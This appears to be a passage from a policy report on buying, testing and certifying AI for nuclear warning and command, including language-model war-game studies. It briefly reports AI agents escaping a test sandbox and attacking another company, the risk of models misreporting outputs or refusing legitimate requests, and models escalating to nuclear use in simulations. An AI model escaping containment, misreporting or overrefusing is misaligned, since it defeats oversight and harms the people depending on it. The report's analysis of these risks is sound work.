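Finally, someone has to be able to take the system out of service. NSPM-11 requires that no supplier be able to disable a system that the armed forces depend on, which protects a warning centre from losing its software during a dispute or a bankruptcy. But it also means a company that discovers a dangerous fault can't switch the model off itself. It has to reach an official who can, and that official's right to withdraw the model is of little use if the ministry has scrapped the old system and has no other software to fall back on.

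### Evidence that buying practices cause accidents

Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist at George Washington University, argues that contract terms affect what happens in a command post more directly than they appear to. In *Machine Failing* (2024), he says scholars of military accidents concentrate on crews and commanders and neglect the companies that designed the software years earlier. According to a study of military aviation mishaps that he cites, 70 to 90 per cent of the decisions relevant to safety were made at the concept stage.

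Ding mainly criticizes the "waterfall" model of development, in which the military specifies what it wants, a contractor designs and builds it, and its operators get to try it only near the end. By then, changing the design costs too much, so confusing displays and known hazards stay in place, and nobody has learned how operators will really use the system.

Ding examined three accidents and one success by process tracing, which means following the records of a case step by step to see which proposed causes left evidence. His sources included declassified documents and interviews with contractors and officials. He compared his explanation with two older ones. One is that accidents are unavoidable in systems so complex and fast that small faults combine before anyone can intervene. The other is that experienced organisations with a strong safety culture can prevent accidents. A case would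 support Ding's explanation if people knew about the hazard, better training would not have removed it, and the development process had left it unfixed.

In 1988 the crew of the USS Vincennes reported that a climbing airliner was descending. The ship's AEGIS display didn't show whether an aircraft's altitude was rising or falling, so sailors had to compare readings in their heads or on scratch pads. Matt Jaffe, an engineer at RCA, which built AEGIS, had pushed for such an indicator in the mid-1970s, but RCA left it out. He had served on ships with earlier versions of such systems in the Vietnam War. Jaffe recalled that the Navy would review the requirements document in a single meeting of a few hours. The Navy's 153-page investigation report never mentioned RCA.

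Before the Patriot friendly-fire incidents, testers had found that the system could mistake aircraft for missiles, but nobody corrected the fault. The third accident was the 2017 collision of the destroyer USS John S. McCain with an oil tanker near Singapore, which killed ten sailors. In backup mode, the destroyer's touch-screen controls let crew at several stations take charge of the steering, and they lost track of who controlled which propeller. The Navy had not consulted its own specialists in how people use equipment. Sailors later told investigators that they regularly disabled the touch screen to avoid turning the rudder by accident.

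The success was the program that scheduled flights for the 2021 evacuation of Kabul. Kessel Run, an Air Force software unit that develops its tools in short cycles with its users, supplied it. When the number of flights overwhelmed it, engineers tested fixes on a separate copy, took advice from users and repaired the program within 12 hours.

Ding makes a convincing case that the way a military buys software can create hazards. The Vincennes evidence is particularly good because somebody asked for the missing feature more than a decade before the accident. His evidence that reform prevents accidents is much weaker. He chose three of his four cases from accidents, so they can't show how many waterfall projects run safely, and he has no accident rates for either method. All four cases are American, and the one success was a single 17-day operation in which a software error might have left an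 aircraft without a refuelling tanker.

Ding himself doubts that nuclear command should adopt continuous delivery of new software without fixed requirements. Consulting operators early carries over better. NORAD got a display that showed its staff what they were sending to other command posts only after the false alarms of 1980. An officer shown a mock-up of the system might have asked for that display years earlier. A ministry could let warning officers try successive versions on recorded data, then freeze the one that goes into service.

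### Buying from a commercial AI laboratory

Freezing a version is harder when the supplier is a commercial AI laboratory. Raytheon wrote Patriot's software for a military customer, but a laboratory trains a general-purpose model for many customers and changes it for reasons unrelated to missile warning, such as making its answers shorter or cheaper to produce. It may stop supporting the version the ministry tested. It also has commercial reasons to keep its training methods secret.

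Assessment is already slower than development. Basumallik and colleagues note that laboratories release new frontier models many times a year, but that the Pentagon's framework for assessing them isn't due until June 2027. NSPM-11 meanwhile gave agencies 120 days, until early October 2026, to revise their procurement so that they could adopt the most advanced models rapidly. The Pentagon therefore had to speed up its procurement eight months before its assessment framework was due.

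One solution is to buy a fixed copy of the model that runs on the ministry's own computers, instead of access to a service that the laboratory runs. New versions then reach the nuclear system only when someone installs them. The ministry would give up some improvements and would have to pay for security fixes to a model that other customers had stopped using.

An article in The Cipher Brief suggests limiting what the general model does. It calls for the government to accredit each model for a specific use rather than give it a blanket "safe for government" seal. A general model could coordinate the work while narrower programs, each tested for one function, carry it out. In a warning centre, for example, the model might pass an officer's question to the existing trajectory software and return the answer. An update to the general model could then do less damage, though the model might still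 misreport what the software had calculated.

A ministry also needs people who know what to ask for. Wehsener and colleagues interviewed specialists and ran a tabletop exercise for a study sponsored by the State Department. They found that policymakers knew too little about AI to identify ways of evaluating it. The researchers were unsure whether to train policymakers or give them access to experts. They want the government to consult AI scientists as it consulted nuclear physicists during the Cold War. They also want governments and companies to agree on standards for trust and safety.

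Cooperation between government and AI laboratories is useful because a laboratory knows its model's weaknesses better than any customer does, but it also wants to sell the model. NSPM-11 provides for joint exercises in which government and company teams attack a system to find its flaws, and for a reserve of AI specialists from outside government. The reserve could give buyers a second opinion, provided its members don't work for the supplier.

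### Anthropic and the Pentagon

In February 2026 a disagreement over permitted uses became public. Axios' *Pentagon threatens to cut off Anthropic in AI safeguards dispute* (2026) reported that the Pentagon was pressing four leading laboratories to let the military use their models for "all lawful purposes", including weapons development and battlefield operations. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, had not agreed. According to Fortune (2026), its contract and the safeguards built into its models both restricted military use for mass surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous weapons.

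Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that frontier AI systems were "not reliable enough to power fully autonomous weapons". Fortune reported that the company said it wanted only narrow assurances, and that the Pentagon's proposed compromise came with "legalese that would allow those safeguards to be disregarded at will".

Before the company's statement, Sean Parnell, the Pentagon's chief spokesman, had posted on social media that the department would not let "ANY company dictate the terms" of its operational decisions. PPC Land reports that Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering, told CBS News that law and Pentagon policy already barred the uses Anthropic feared. Officials threatened to label the company a supply chain risk, or to use the Defense Production Act, a Cold War law, to gain broader authority over its products. According to Fortune, Amodei said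 these threats were contradictory because one implied that Anthropic was a danger and the other that Claude was essential.

Michael's point weakens both positions. If the law already forbade these uses, the Pentagon had little reason to refuse a clause repeating the ban, and Anthropic had little reason to want one unless it doubted that the law would hold. The company evidently wanted a limit that officials could not remove by changing their own policy, and the fate of the 2024 memorandum four months later suggests that this concern was reasonable. The Pentagon's concern was also reasonable, because voters can't remove a company's executives and a commander can't plan around permission that a supplier might withdraw.

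The argument turned to nuclear weapons when Michael asked Amodei a hypothetical question about a missile attack. Albergotti (2026), in *Pentagon's Anthropic feud deepened after tense exchange over missile attacks*, dates the exchange to early December 2025 and says it concerned hypersonic missiles heading for the United States. A defence official instead described a meeting in January and an intercontinental ballistic missile, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026). In the official's version, which Futurism repeats, Amodei answered, "You could call us and we'd work it out." The quotation comes from a critic, and the Inquirer reports that the two sides gave starkly different accounts of the conversation, so Amodei may not have said it.

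Michael later explained that the scenario mattered to him because he wanted AI for Golden Dome, the planned American missile defence system. SecurityWeek reports that he gave the example of having 90 seconds to respond to a Chinese hypersonic missile, when a human operator might be unable to tell by eye what to shoot at.

Both versions of the question concern shooting missiles down. Firing an interceptor at a false target would usually do far less harm than launching a nuclear weapon, so the case for letting software act quickly is stronger for missile defence. The more plausible route to inadvertent nuclear use is an officer believing a model's faulty summary of warning data. Neither of Anthropic's two restrictions covers such summaries, and a standard of "all lawful purposes" would also allow them, so either side could have won the argument without making nuclear warning safer.

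The episode does show why a buyer has to settle permitted uses before a system enters service. Nobody could negotiate with a supplier during a missile's half-hour flight. Staff should test restrictions built into a model especially carefully, because a model trained to refuse some military requests might also refuse a legitimate one.

NSPM-11 has since given the government more leverage over suppliers by directing agencies to end contracts, as far as the law permits, with companies that repeatedly act against the memorandum's policies. The Council on Foreign Relations says this is largely considered a response to the Pentagon's legal battle with Anthropic. The memorandum doesn't mention contractual limits on use, so its effect on them depends largely on how agencies interpret it. A laboratory that doubts its model is fit for nuclear warning might keep quiet to protect its other contracts.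 A contract could require the supplier to state which uses it has tested and which it advises against, while leaving the decision to the government.

### Strict vetting, delay and the number of suppliers

Many people in defence think the Pentagon already buys software too slowly. The Defense Innovation Board (2019), a group of outside advisers, told Congress that slow development was a leading source of risk because it kept useful tools from troops. The Hudson Institute criticises treating software as a finished product, a habit that has made each new software version for the F-35 fighter take years. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth went further in a January 2026 memo quoted by Basumallik and colleagues, writing that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment".

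Delays in fixing known software faults can kill people. Ding describes a timing error in Patriot's software during the 1991 Gulf War that grew the longer the computer ran. Specialists knew about it and had written a repair, but they gave it low priority because they didn't expect crews to run the system for that long without a restart. A Patriot battery then failed to intercept a Scud missile that killed 28 American soldiers in their barracks.

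Strict rules may also leave fewer companies willing to sell. Large defence contractors can afford lawyers and inspections more easily than small firms can, and a laboratory with plenty of commercial customers may decide that a nuclear contract isn't worth the trouble. NSPM-11 says that earlier bureaucracy created dangerous dependence on single vendors. In nuclear warning, a shortage of suppliers would also be a safety problem, because buying two channels that share no AI would be harder.

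The case for speed is weaker in nuclear command than on a battlefield. A ministry that already has working rule-based warning software loses little if vetting a learned model takes another year, but it loses much more if it has to wait a year to repair a fault in software it already uses. New tools could therefore go through slow vetting while repairs take a faster route. Engineers would run the repaired version on recorded data alongside the live version before switching over. The ministry could pay for the inspections itself so that the cost doesn't drive small firms away.

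Congress has sought both safeguards on military AI and faster adoption. The 2026 act orders the Pentagon to weigh the drawbacks of slowing AI development against the security benefits when it sets requirements for contractors. The Senate Armed Services Committee lists faster software procurement among the aims of its fiscal year 2027 bill. Liang (2026), in *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*, says the same bill stresses human judgment and responsibility while urging the department to "maximize uses" of autonomous weapons and military AI. Basumallik and colleagues report that drafts from the two chambers also include reporting of AI incidents and more competition among suppliers. Congress had still not passed the fiscal 2027 bill in mid-November 2026, according to The Legal 500's *The 2026 Midterms And The National Security Outlook* (2026) and Defense Daily.

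### How a system gets past the checks

Officials can waive a rule for good reasons and then forget about the waiver. The 2026 act lets the secretary of defence exempt banned foreign AI case by case for research, evaluation and some national security work. Analysts may well need to study a Chinese model to learn what Chinese forces could do with it. The risk is that they find it useful and keep it for other work. Under NSPM-11, waivers for suppliers that would otherwise lose their contracts can last no more than one year, and agency heads must report them to two White House advisers within 30 days.

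Waivers for autonomous weapons show how a time limit can fail. The Pentagon must tell Congress how long it expects each waiver to last, but Basumallik and colleagues point out that it need not report an extension. For nuclear systems, a safer rule would be to remove the software on the day the waiver expires unless a named official has renewed the waiver in writing.

An update can also escape scrutiny because it looks trivial. A supplier might adjust a model to write shorter summaries and tell the ministry, in good faith, that the change is cosmetic. The old version always mentioned when a radar was out of service, but the new one leaves this out when nothing else seems wrong. Months later, an officer could read that the radars have detected no missiles and not realise that one of them is out of service. A test of accuracy alone would not catch the problem, because the model's ability to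 recognise a missile has not changed.

Reviewers may never see a component if another office bought it for a different purpose. Suppose a logistics command buys a language model to summarise maintenance reports, under a contract that lets the supplier update it every week. A contractor building a readiness display for nuclear commanders then connects the display to the same model because it is already approved and paid for. The ministry vets the display and the contractor, but the model is still covered by the maintenance contract, so its supplier can keep updating it every week. To prevent this, the contract for the display would have to list every model inside it, including those supplied by subcontractors or other offices, and apply the nuclear terms to each one.

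## Testing AI before it is connected

A contract can require a supplier to list every model inside a warning display, but the ministry can't tell from the list whether the models work. Test and evaluation is the formal process a military uses to check that a system meets its specification and works in realistic conditions. In nuclear command, control and communications (NC3), most of this testing has to happen before the system is connected to anything officers rely on. Otherwise they could mistake a test for an attack, as they did in November 1979.

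Testing finds faults, but someone then has to act on them. Testers found that the Patriot system tended to mistake aircraft for missiles, and nobody acted on the finding. For nuclear warning, the acceptable failure rates are also too low for any practical number of tests to measure.

### The steps of a test programme

A ministry could build a test sequence for NC3 mostly from steps that military testers already use. Suppose it wants a model that combines satellite and radar data to show officers whether an attack is under way.

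Engineers would start by writing requirements, such as a maximum rate of false attack warnings, a time limit for each answer and a duty to report any sensor that is out of service. They would have to set the limits before seeing any test results, because otherwise a programme running late could lower the standard to whatever the model had achieved.

Testers would then run the model on recorded data from space launches, missile tests and past false alarms, and on simulated attacks. They should withhold some recordings from the supplier, because a model trained on the test cases can score perfectly and still fail on a new event. If the product contains a language model, testers have to repeat each question several times, since the same question can produce different answers.

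In the next tests, a separate team would try to deceive the model with decoys or false data, and testers would simulate damage by removing or corrupting some of its inputs. They would check whether the model's stated confidence falls along with its accuracy. A model that still reports 99 per cent confidence after losing half its radars may be more dangerous than one that makes more mistakes but reports its uncertainty, because officers would have no reason to question the overconfident model.

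After that, the model would run in parallel with the existing system. It would receive live data, but only the test engineers would see its answers, so that nobody on the watch floor came to depend on an unapproved tool. The run should last at least a year, because the angle of sunlight that fooled the Soviet satellites in September 1983 depended on the time of year. Data should flow only towards the model. This precaution matters most for AI agents that can operate other software. OpenAI reported that in July 2026 its agents got out of a test environment during a cybersecurity evaluation and attacked another company, Hugging Face.

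If the model passes, an official outside the programme would certify one version of it for one job, with named sensors and an expiry date. The official needs the power to refuse, which would have helped with the Patriot missile system. After any later change, testers would have to repeat the whole set of tests and run the new version in parallel for a while. Engineers can often work out which functions a change to ordinary software affects, but retraining a learned model can alter its behaviour almost anywhere. An update that helps it recognise one rocket might change its response to another. This testing is expensive, which is a good reason to update rarely.

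No one has published a comparison of accident rates in warning centres with and without such a programme. Certification might even increase automation bias if officers took it as proof that they no longer needed to check the model's output. Giving them the list of cases in which the model failed would probably help them calibrate their trust more than telling them it had passed.

### Nuclear weapon certification and Directive 3000.09

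The United States already certifies its nuclear weapons against numerical standards. Criteria from 1968, named after the Pentagon official Carl Walske, limit the chance that a faulty component makes a weapon detonate. In normal storage and handling, the limit is 1 in a billion over the weapon's lifetime. In an accident such as a fire or a plane crash, it is 1 in a million. A related rule requires that if a bomb's conventional explosive goes off at a single point, the chance of a nuclear yield greater than that of four pounds of TNT must be no more than 1 in a million.

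Engineers show this without testing a billion bombs, by designing the weapon so that they can calculate the risk from simple parts. "Strong links" are switches that keep electrical power away from the detonators until they receive a distinctive signal that an accident is very unlikely to produce. "Weak links" are parts that the weapon needs to detonate. They fail early in a fire, which disables the weapon before the heat can defeat the strong links. Engineers can burn, crush and electrify each part separately, and can explain its behavior with physics.

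The method behind the 1-in-a-billion figure doesn't apply to a warning model, because the model has no equivalent of a weak link that fails predictably at a known temperature. The criteria also don't cover a missile launched on a false warning, because they address accidental use and the missile would be working as its designers intended.

Another American practice applies better to AI. Analysts independent of the developers examine the Air Force's nuclear weapon software specifically for faults that could contribute to an unintended launch or detonation. A similar team could examine the software around an AI model, though it could not trace the model's reasoning line by line.

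The Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), better known as Directive 3000.09, sets the main American rules on autonomy in weapons. It took effect on 25 January 2023 and replaced a 2012 version. Michael Horowitz, the Pentagon official who briefed reporters on it, called the changes "relatively minor clarifications and refinements", according to Breaking Defense. The directive requires realistic testing, including against adversaries who adapt, and more testing after a system changes.

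These are sensible rules for NC3, but the directive exempts systems that are not weapons, so it probably would not apply to software that only fuses warning data. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* argues that the Pentagon should treat the software that fuses sensor feeds and selects targets as a weapon system in its own right. CSIS has conventional targeting in mind, but its definition might bring some nuclear tools under the directive's testing rules.

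The Pentagon has had an opportunity to make that change. NSPM-11, the presidential memorandum of June 2026, ordered an update of the directive within 90 days, by 3 September, and a review every year after that. The update was still pending in late July, according to Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*, so the 2023 version was still in force then. The memorandum also calls for national security AI to be reliable, robust, steerable and controllable, as Edwards (2026) reports in *Trump Issues AI National Security Directive*, but testers can't apply those criteria until someone defines them numerically.

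A defence secretary can rewrite a directive without asking Congress. The *Responsible Artificial Intelligence Defense Act of 2026*, a U.S. Senate bill, would put planning and oversight of autonomous weapons and AI purchases into permanent law.

The Pentagon has cut the staff who would check the test results. In May 2025 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered the Office of the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation to shrink to 30 civilians, 15 military personnel and one senior executive, about half its previous size. The office reports to the secretary and to Congress on whether major weapons work. The armed services still have their own testers, who work for the organisations that want the weapons.

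### How little a clean test record proves

If a model fails in a fraction *p* of cases, the chance that it passes all of *n* independent tests is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. For small *p* this is close to e^(−*np*), which falls to 5 per cent when *np* is about 3. After *n* tests without a failure, testers can therefore be 95 per cent confident that the failure rate is below about 3/*n*. For example, 3,000 tests without a failure give 95 per cent confidence that the rate is below about 1 in 1,000.

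Suppose a warning system screens 10,000 events a day, and the ministry will accept one false attack warning a century. The system would screen about 365 million events in that time, so its failure rate can't exceed 1 in 365 million. To show this, testers would need to run three times as many realistic tests, or about 1.1 billion, without a failure.

Running the model in parallel would not quickly show that false attack verdicts are rare. If it produced none in a year, testers could only rule out a rate of more than about three a year. To rule out a rate of more than one a century, they would have to run it for 300 years without a false verdict.

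Computers could run a billion simulated events quickly, but the results would only be as reliable as the simulation. If the simulation's designers had not thought of sunlight reflecting off high clouds, a model could pass every test and still report such a reflection as an attack. Simulated events also may not be independent. Ten thousand variations on one clear night might amount to a single test of how the model handles clear nights.

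Testing whether the model would miss a real attack is even harder, because no recording of a nuclear missile attack exists. Test launches show what a missile's plume looks like, but not what hundreds of plumes look like while an enemy is trying to blind the sensors.

NASA engineers Ricky Butler and George Finelli argued in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993) that testing cannot feasibly show that software is as reliable as life-critical uses require. They were concerned with aircraft controls, for which a typical target is a 1-in-a-billion chance of catastrophic failure during a ten-hour flight. Demonstrating that would require running one copy of the software for more than a million years, or 10,000 copies at once for more than a century.

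Butler and Finelli also considered two ways around the problem. The first is to plot how the failure rate falls as engineers find and fix faults, then extend the curve, but nobody can check that the curve continues so far beyond the data. The second is to have several teams write the program separately and let the versions vote. If each version fails one time in 1,000, and they fail independently, two will fail together only one time in a million. But Butler and Finelli argued that proving independence would take as much testing as proving reliability directly.

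An experiment by John Knight and Nancy Leveson (1986) showed why it is risky to assume that separately written programs will fail independently. They had students write 27 versions of a program that decides whether to launch an interceptor at an incoming missile, and ran each on a million test cases. The students worked separately, but their programs failed on the same cases far more often than they would have by chance, because some cases were difficult for everyone.

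Bev Littlewood and Lorenzo Strigini used probability theory in 1993 to show that if the only evidence about a system is that it has run for some period without failing, its chance of running that long again without failing is about even. A year of running an AI system alongside the existing one without a failure would therefore be weak evidence that it would be reliable for the next decade, unless engineers also had good reasons to trust the design.

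Most replies to this argument are about finding such reasons. The options include simpler components, redundancy, formal proof and narrower uses.

**Simpler components.** A ministry could put a small rule-based program between the model and the officers. The program might reject any attack verdict when every radar was working and none had detected anything. It would be short enough for analysts to examine every path through it, but it would catch only the errors its programmers had anticipated. If the model mistook a research rocket for an attack, and both satellites and radar had detected the rocket, this rule would not reject the verdict.

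If a system used two redundant, independent channels that had to agree, each could fail about once in 19,000 events and the system would still give only about one false verdict a century. Testers could show that a channel met this standard by running about 57,000 tests on it without a failure. But if there were even a 1-in-a-million chance that both channels made the same mistake on the same event, there would be about 365 extra false verdicts a century.

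A formal proof can sometimes establish that a program meets its specification for every possible input. Researchers completed one in 2009 for seL4, the small core of an operating system, and others have since proved some properties of small neural networks for avoiding aircraft collisions. A proof could show that a program never reports an attack when all its sensors detect nothing, but not that the model recognises attacks, because nobody can define an attack exactly in terms of pixels and radar returns.

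**Narrower uses.** A tool that analysts consult 100 times a year would have only 10,000 uses in a century. Testers could support a claim of one error a century with 30,000 clean tests, which is feasible if the tests can be made realistic. The ministry could also restrict what the output can do, for instance by letting the model mark an alert as doubtful but never raise one. The model might still wrongly dismiss a real warning, so officers would need to see the original alert. *Strategic nuclear war twice as likely to occur by accident*, a forum post about AI war games, suggests a similar rule for treaties, under which AI systems could veto an escalation but never start one.

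These replies either give the model a smaller role or make the safety claim about something other than the model. They don't support the claim that testing can show a model is safe enough to issue attack verdicts on its own.

### Setting a limit on the risk of launch

Most governments promise that a human will decide on nuclear use, without saying what risk of accidental launch is acceptable. In *Beyond Human-in-the-Loop* (War on the Rocks), Saltini and Pan (2024) want the United States and China to also agree on a numerical limit, such as a risk below 1 in 10 million a year. States could choose how to keep the whole system under that limit, with or without AI.

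The idea comes from the regulation of civil reactors. American regulators originally required specific safety features without calculating how likely each accident was. The 1975 Reactor Safety Study estimated those probabilities, and regulators used such methods more after the 1979 Three Mile Island accident. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission uses the example of a skydiver to explain rules that set a required result but leave the method open. The parachute must open above 5,000 feet, whether by rip-cord or by an automatic device.

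| Standard | What it limits | Highest acceptable chance |
|---|---|---|
| US weapon criteria, 1968 | Accidental detonation in normal conditions | 1 in a billion over the weapon's life |
| US weapon criteria, 1968 | Accidental detonation in a fire or crash | 1 in a million per accident |
| US reactor benchmark, 1986 | Large release of radioactive material | 1 in a million per reactor each year |
| Saltini and Pan's proposal, 2024 | Accidental nuclear launch | 1 in 10 million a year |

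Engineers would estimate the risk with an event tree, which starts with a fault and multiplies the chances that each safeguard fails to stop it. Saltini and Pan describe a tree that begins with AI generating false threat data. They call the outcome accidental, but if a leader acts on the false data, the resulting nuclear use is inadvertent.

They give no probabilities, so these are only illustrative. Suppose a model falsely reports an attack once every ten years. A second system fails to correct the error one time in 1,000, officers then miss it one time in 100, and the leader orders a launch one time in 10. The yearly risk is 0.1 × 0.001 × 0.01 × 0.1, or 1 in 10 million, which equals the limit. But officers might be much more likely to miss the error when two systems agree. If they missed it half the time, the risk would be 1 in 200,000, or fifty times the limit.

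The calculation is useful even though its inputs are guesses, because it shows that the officers' independence matters more in this design than a slightly better model would. Both versions of the tree meet a promise to keep a human in the loop, but one is less safe than the other.

A tree that comes out below the limit is not enough reason to certify a system as safe. Saltini and Pan accept that these methods handle human and organisational failures poorly, and automation bias makes officers' failures more likely. An office that wanted its system approved could also pass by changing one guess. Reactor engineers can check their estimates against thousands of reactor-years of operation and several meltdowns, but the record on nuclear launches can confirm little. At least two states have had nuclear weapons since 1949, and by the 3/*n* rule, 77 years without inadvertent use rule out only a yearly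 risk above about 4 per cent, nearly 400,000 times the proposed limit.

Saltini and Pan's broader goal, that AI should not increase the risk of nuclear war, is also hard to verify because nobody knows the present risk. They accept that countries may be unable to quantify it with confidence, but think trying would still be worthwhile because it would show how little a promise of human control guarantees. A ministry could reasonably use event trees to compare designs and reject the worst, and set firm numerical limits only for parts it can measure, such as how often the model gives a wrong result on recorded data.

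Civil nuclear regulators have begun to consider how they would judge AI. Nuclear News' *OECD NEA project gets ahead of AI use in nuclear industry* (2026) describes an exercise run by the OECD's Nuclear Energy Agency, in which regulators, plant operators and technologists worked through a mock safety case for AI that detects anomalies in a reactor's live data. They recommended independent checks on the data and tight limits to stop the AI from operating outside the conditions it was trained for. For decisions with serious consequences, they thought the AI's own explanations should be backed by other barriers, such as rule-based software or a physics model that would corroborate its output.

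This was a paper exercise, so it provides no evidence that the safeguards prevent accidents. Reactors are also an easier case than nuclear warning. Physics predicts how hot a reactor should be, and normally nobody is trying to deceive its thermometers, but no equation predicts what an adversary will do. A reactor operator who distrusts the AI can usually shut the reactor down. A warning officer has no equally safe choice, because ignoring a real attack is also dangerous. A doctrine of waiting for impact would come close to providing one. If regulators still want an independent check on AI in reactors, a nuclear command has even more reason to require one.

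### Language models in simulated crises

Experts disagree about what to do in a nuclear crisis, so a ministry can't test a language model's advice by comparing it with correct answers. Researchers have instead put models into fictional crises and recorded their choices.

*Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) is the best-known early study, and Saltini cited it as a warning about decision support. Eight imaginary nations, all run by the same model, interacted for 14 turns, choosing from 27 kinds of action that ranged from trade agreements to nuclear strikes. The researchers tried five models and three starting points: a neutral one, an invasion and a cyberattack. All five models escalated in ways that were hard to predict, and in rare cases they used nuclear weapons. The models included GPT-4 and Claude 2, which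 are long out of date, and one that had not had the usual safety training.

In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) tested three much newer models: GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash. They played 21 games, totalling 329 turns, as leaders of two nuclear-armed states loosely modelled on the Cold War superpowers. On each turn, a model assessed the situation, predicted its opponent's move, and chose a public signal and a private action, which did not have to match. Both sides moved at the same time.

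At least one side used tactical nuclear weapons in 95 per cent of the games, and 76 per cent escalated to threats of strategic nuclear attack. Three games ended in all-out nuclear war. The models could make concessions, from minimal ones to complete surrender, but none did.

In Payne's games, GPT-5.2 used tactical nuclear weapons in 17 per cent of the open-ended games and in every game with a time limit. Payne notes that the deadlines came with particular scenarios, which may explain part of the difference. This is still probably his most useful result for a ministry, because a missile warning always comes with a deadline, and a model that seemed cautious in tests without one might not be cautious in use.

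The 95 per cent figure is less informative than it looks, because the game's rules favoured escalation. The side that took the more aggressive action gained territory in proportion to how much more aggressive it was, and a large enough lead in territory won the game. Random accidents also replaced some actions with more aggressive ones, but never with milder ones. According to *Strategic nuclear war twice as likely to occur by accident*, there were 46 of these accidents, and they caused two of the three all-out wars. In both cases GPT-5.2 had chosen something less extreme. Some of the tactical strikes may have been accidents too.

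Panda and Reddie (2026) argue in *I'm Sorry, Dave. I'm Afraid I Can't De-escalate* that such games are commonly misinterpreted, because the results are evidence about language models and not about how people behave in a crisis, which is what war games exist to study. They also find the escalation unsurprising, given what the models learn from. Published writing on nuclear strategy is mostly about threats and resolve, with little on how to de-escalate or accept defeat, and governments exaggerate their willingness to use nuclear weapons in order to deter attack. The objection about interpretation matters less when a ministry is deciding whether to buy a model, because the ministry wants to know how the model behaves. Another War on the Rocks article warns that in long games AI players tend to make things up as the text gets longer, while still sounding confident.

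The largest test so far uses single questions instead of games. Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues (2026), in *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark*, gave eight models 151 scenarios written by specialists in international relations. They changed the country that the model advised and added sentences about the threat, which produced 9,514 prompts. They put each prompt to every model five times and collected about 380,000 answers.

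Half of the scenarios concerned escalation. In these, the models chose to use nuclear weapons less than 2 per cent of the time, but the share of answers in which they threatened or used them ranged from 8 per cent for ERNIE to 23 per cent for GLM, both Chinese models. Averaged across the models, this share was 31 per cent when they advised North Korea and 10 per cent when they advised the United States. Jensen and colleagues don't call this difference bias, because the two states have different doctrines.

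The two studies' rates of nuclear use, under 2 per cent of answers and 95 per cent of games, are compatible because the studies count different things. Payne's games averaged about 16 turns, with two players choosing on each, or about 31 decisions per game. If each decision had an independent 2 per cent chance of nuclear use, nearly half of such games would include it. The scoring, the accidents and the use of different models could account for much of the remaining gap. A low rate per answer is therefore not reassuring for a ministry whose staff will consult the model dozens of times in one crisis.

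The models' answers often changed between runs, which is the most worrying result for decision support. All five runs agreed on only 43 per cent of the escalation prompts. On 24 per cent, a model chose a nuclear option in some runs and a non-nuclear one in others. An officer who asked only once could not tell that the next answer might be the opposite. Language may also matter. Jensen and colleagues cite a study in which some models recommended a nuclear strike far less often when they reasoned in Japanese than in English.

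Multiple-choice questions imitate a crisis poorly, since the models could not ask for more information or consult an ally. When the researchers added "None of the above" to a sample of prompts, models chose it in 19 per cent of the escalation answers, though most of the alternatives they gave resembled a listed option. The study also has no human baseline, so it can't show whether experts would have been more restrained or more consistent. In an earlier war game about a US-China conflict, which had no nuclear options, models could be more aggressive than national-security experts.

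None of these studies measured whether a model's advice changed what a human leader decided, and none tested software configured for a real command post. A ministry would have to test its own system with similar questions many times, under deadlines and with its own documents and instructions. It could reject a model that switched between nuclear and non-nuclear advice, but it should not assume that a consistent model is cautious. In Jensen and colleagues' test, Gemini gave the most consistent answers on escalation and also recommended using nuclear weapons more often than any other model.

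## Training operators and leaders

Even a model that has passed every test will sometimes be wrong, and the officers on duty will have to notice when it is. Many governments have already agreed to train people for this. In February 2023 the United States introduced a political declaration on military AI, and nearly 60 countries had endorsed it by October 2024. Under the final text, reproduced in AGORA's *Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of AI and Autonomy* (2023), states should train everyone who uses military AI, or approves its use, to "sufficiently understand the capabilities and limitations of those systems", partly to reduce automation bias.

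The clause is not legally binding, and it doesn't specify a syllabus, a number of hours or a test that trainees must pass. In *The Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy*, Steene and Jenks (2023) explain that the declaration covers software that supports decisions or fuses intelligence data. Steene is a Pentagon adviser who helped develop the declaration. A warning model would therefore come under the clause, although the declaration doesn't mention nuclear weapons. Steene and Jenks apply the clause to operators and commanders. It fits a president less easily, because a president might act on a model's output without having used or approved the model.

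Steene and Jenks also write that understanding a system will reduce the risk of over-trusting it. Experiments only partly support this, and suggest that people learn more from seeing a machine fail than from being told that it can fail.

### What the training would involve

The simplest proposal is to teach officers how their particular system fails. For a model that fuses warning data, instructors could review the cases it got wrong in testing, such as a research rocket misclassified as a missile, and show how its stated confidence changed when a radar dropped out. Medical schools have begun to teach students about AI in a similar way. *Diagnostic reasoning with and without AI* (2026) describes a pilot program in which second-year medical students heard a lecture on what AI can and can't do, then worked through an exercise with a chatbot.

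Instructors could also plant errors in the model's output during exercises. The model would report an attack that the sensors had not detected, or fail to report one that they had, and the instructors would record whether the crew checked its output against the sensor data. Airport software similarly adds pictures of weapons to X-rays of real bags so that screeners have some to find.

In one type of drill, a crew would assess recorded events from the raw sensor data with the model switched off. One of Lin's conditions for a less risky use of AI is that the rest of the system can carry on without it, and that is true only if the staff stay in practice. Crews also need to practise with a model that gives wrong answers, because that is a more dangerous failure than losing the model. In one experiment with a simulated control room, participants got used to an aid that was always right, and the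 experimenters then either took it away or made it wrong. Accuracy fell in both cases, but much further when the aid was wrong.

Finally, political leaders could learn which parts of a warning come from AI and rehearse how they would respond to a false one. *Two Black Boxes*, by Catherine Murphy of the Institute for Security and Technology, calls for AI developers and nuclear policymakers to learn enough about each other's fields to talk to each other. The institute's AI-Nuclear Policy Accelerator gives mid-career national security staff hands-on technical instruction. This is useful because those staff might one day advise a leader, but the leader would still need some preparation.

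### Whether knowing about AI is enough

*Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023; journal version 2024) reports the largest experiment on this question, in which 9,000 people had to decide whether an aircraft in a picture belonged to their own military or an adversary's. About 1,000 participants came from each of nine countries, including the nuclear-armed states America, Russia, China, France and Britain.

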